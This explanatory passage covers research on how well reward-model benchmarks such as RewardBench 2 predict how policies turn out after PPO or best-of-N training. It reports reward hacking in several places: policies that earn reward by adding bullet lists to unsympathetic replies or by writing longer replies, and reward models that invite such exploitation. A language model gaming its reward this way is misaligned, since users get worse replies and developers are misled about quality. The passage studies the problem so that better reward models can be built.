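RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing at random scores 25%.

To check whether benchmark scores predict anything useful, the researchers had 113 reward models choose from 16 replies to each prompt in seven other tests. The replies came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark and in these tests correlated at 0.87.

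They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. Before PPO, the language model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
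| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but PPO with them hardly improved the policy. This happened even though the reward models and the policy were closely related. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues tried a second setting for the KL penalty, and the gap remained.

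The nine well-matched reward models differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark but only 1.2 points after PPO, and higher benchmark scores did not consistently predict better results after PPO. The benchmark could identify bad reward models but not the best of the good ones.

The benchmark's apparent ability to predict PPO results therefore depends on which reward models are compared. Based on the published figures, the correlation is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three that learned from reversed preferences. Neither correlation describes reward models in general, because the researchers chose how many of each kind to include. Four other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

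Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, instead of using the reward model itself. This fits a second theorem by Razin and colleagues, that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely replies and nearly equal scores to another's. In their tests with four public reward models, the best reward model also varied with the policy.

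### Testing on the policy's own replies

An obvious remedy is to test the reward model on replies from the policy that it will train. The experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this. Of the five reward models, the one trained on other models' replies was the most accurate on such replies, at 76.2%, but was only 58.7% accurate on the policy's own. Reward models that were accurate on other models' replies but not on the policy's own were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

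Wen and colleagues found less benefit from measuring accuracy on the policy's own replies. For PPO, accuracy on those replies had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the outcome, compared with 0.61 for accuracy on the benchmark's original mixture of replies. For best-of-N, the correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own replies and 0.75 with the original mixture. The quality of the replies in each pair mattered more than which model had written them.

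Even a perfect test on the policy's own replies covers only the policy before training. In the example with worthless replies, a sample of 1,000 replies would probably contain at most one worthless reply, but after enough training nearly every reply would be worthless. Some developers therefore retrain the reward model as the policy improves, which also lets them test it on the policy's new replies.

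### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Reward models can now write out their reasons before choosing a reply, which allows a different kind of test. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward score rose steadily in both cases. But in separate tests of the policy's abilities, performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and collapsed with RRM-32B.

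Lai and colleagues then measured how often a reward model chose the better reply for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, someone describes a presentation that went terribly. The better reply is sympathetic, but the reward model prefers it for its bulleted list. On a fixed test, this counts as a success. In training, the policy can get the same reward by adding bullets to an unsympathetic reply. Like a surrogate in medicine, the bulleted list was correlated with the good outcome in the data but did not cause it.

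On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning turned on, did so for 11.7% and 12.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 5.6%, but this is probably too low because it also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the other models' reasons matched them.

Two reward models are too few to establish that wrong reasons caused the collapse, but a training experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. Policies trained with this kind of reward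 model did better in mathematics and science, programming, following instructions and general tasks.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar difference between reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer replies. With a 72-billion-parameter one, reply length stayed much more stable and the policy did better on a benchmark of difficult chat requests, even after an adjustment for style. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce better policies, and it mattered more how easily the policy could exploit them.
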